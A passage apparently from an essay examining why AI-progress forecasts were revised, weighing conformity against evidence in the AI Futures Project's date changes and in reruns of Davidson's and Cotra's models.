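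The response to METR's report is another reason for suspicion. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric," and Mowshowitz thinks many were late corrections, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid progress inside their companies. If Mowshowitz is right, the timing of the November revisions depended more on when people started to believe the evidence than on when it appeared.

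The AI Futures Project's forecast changes are hard to explain by conformity alone. In 2025 it moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. It published its reasons each time and reported that its own model had given the latest result a very low probability. But its members chose many of the model's inputs by intuition, and Lifland adjusted the output using his own judgment.

In the 2025 rerun, growth rates that came largely from measurements moved the date by more than five years with Davidson's threshold unchanged. The other six years came from a new threshold, which depended on someone's guess about how much research AI could already do. A forecaster's surroundings could most easily influence the date through thresholds and milestones, which account for more of the movement than growth rates do in both the rerun and Cotra's revision.
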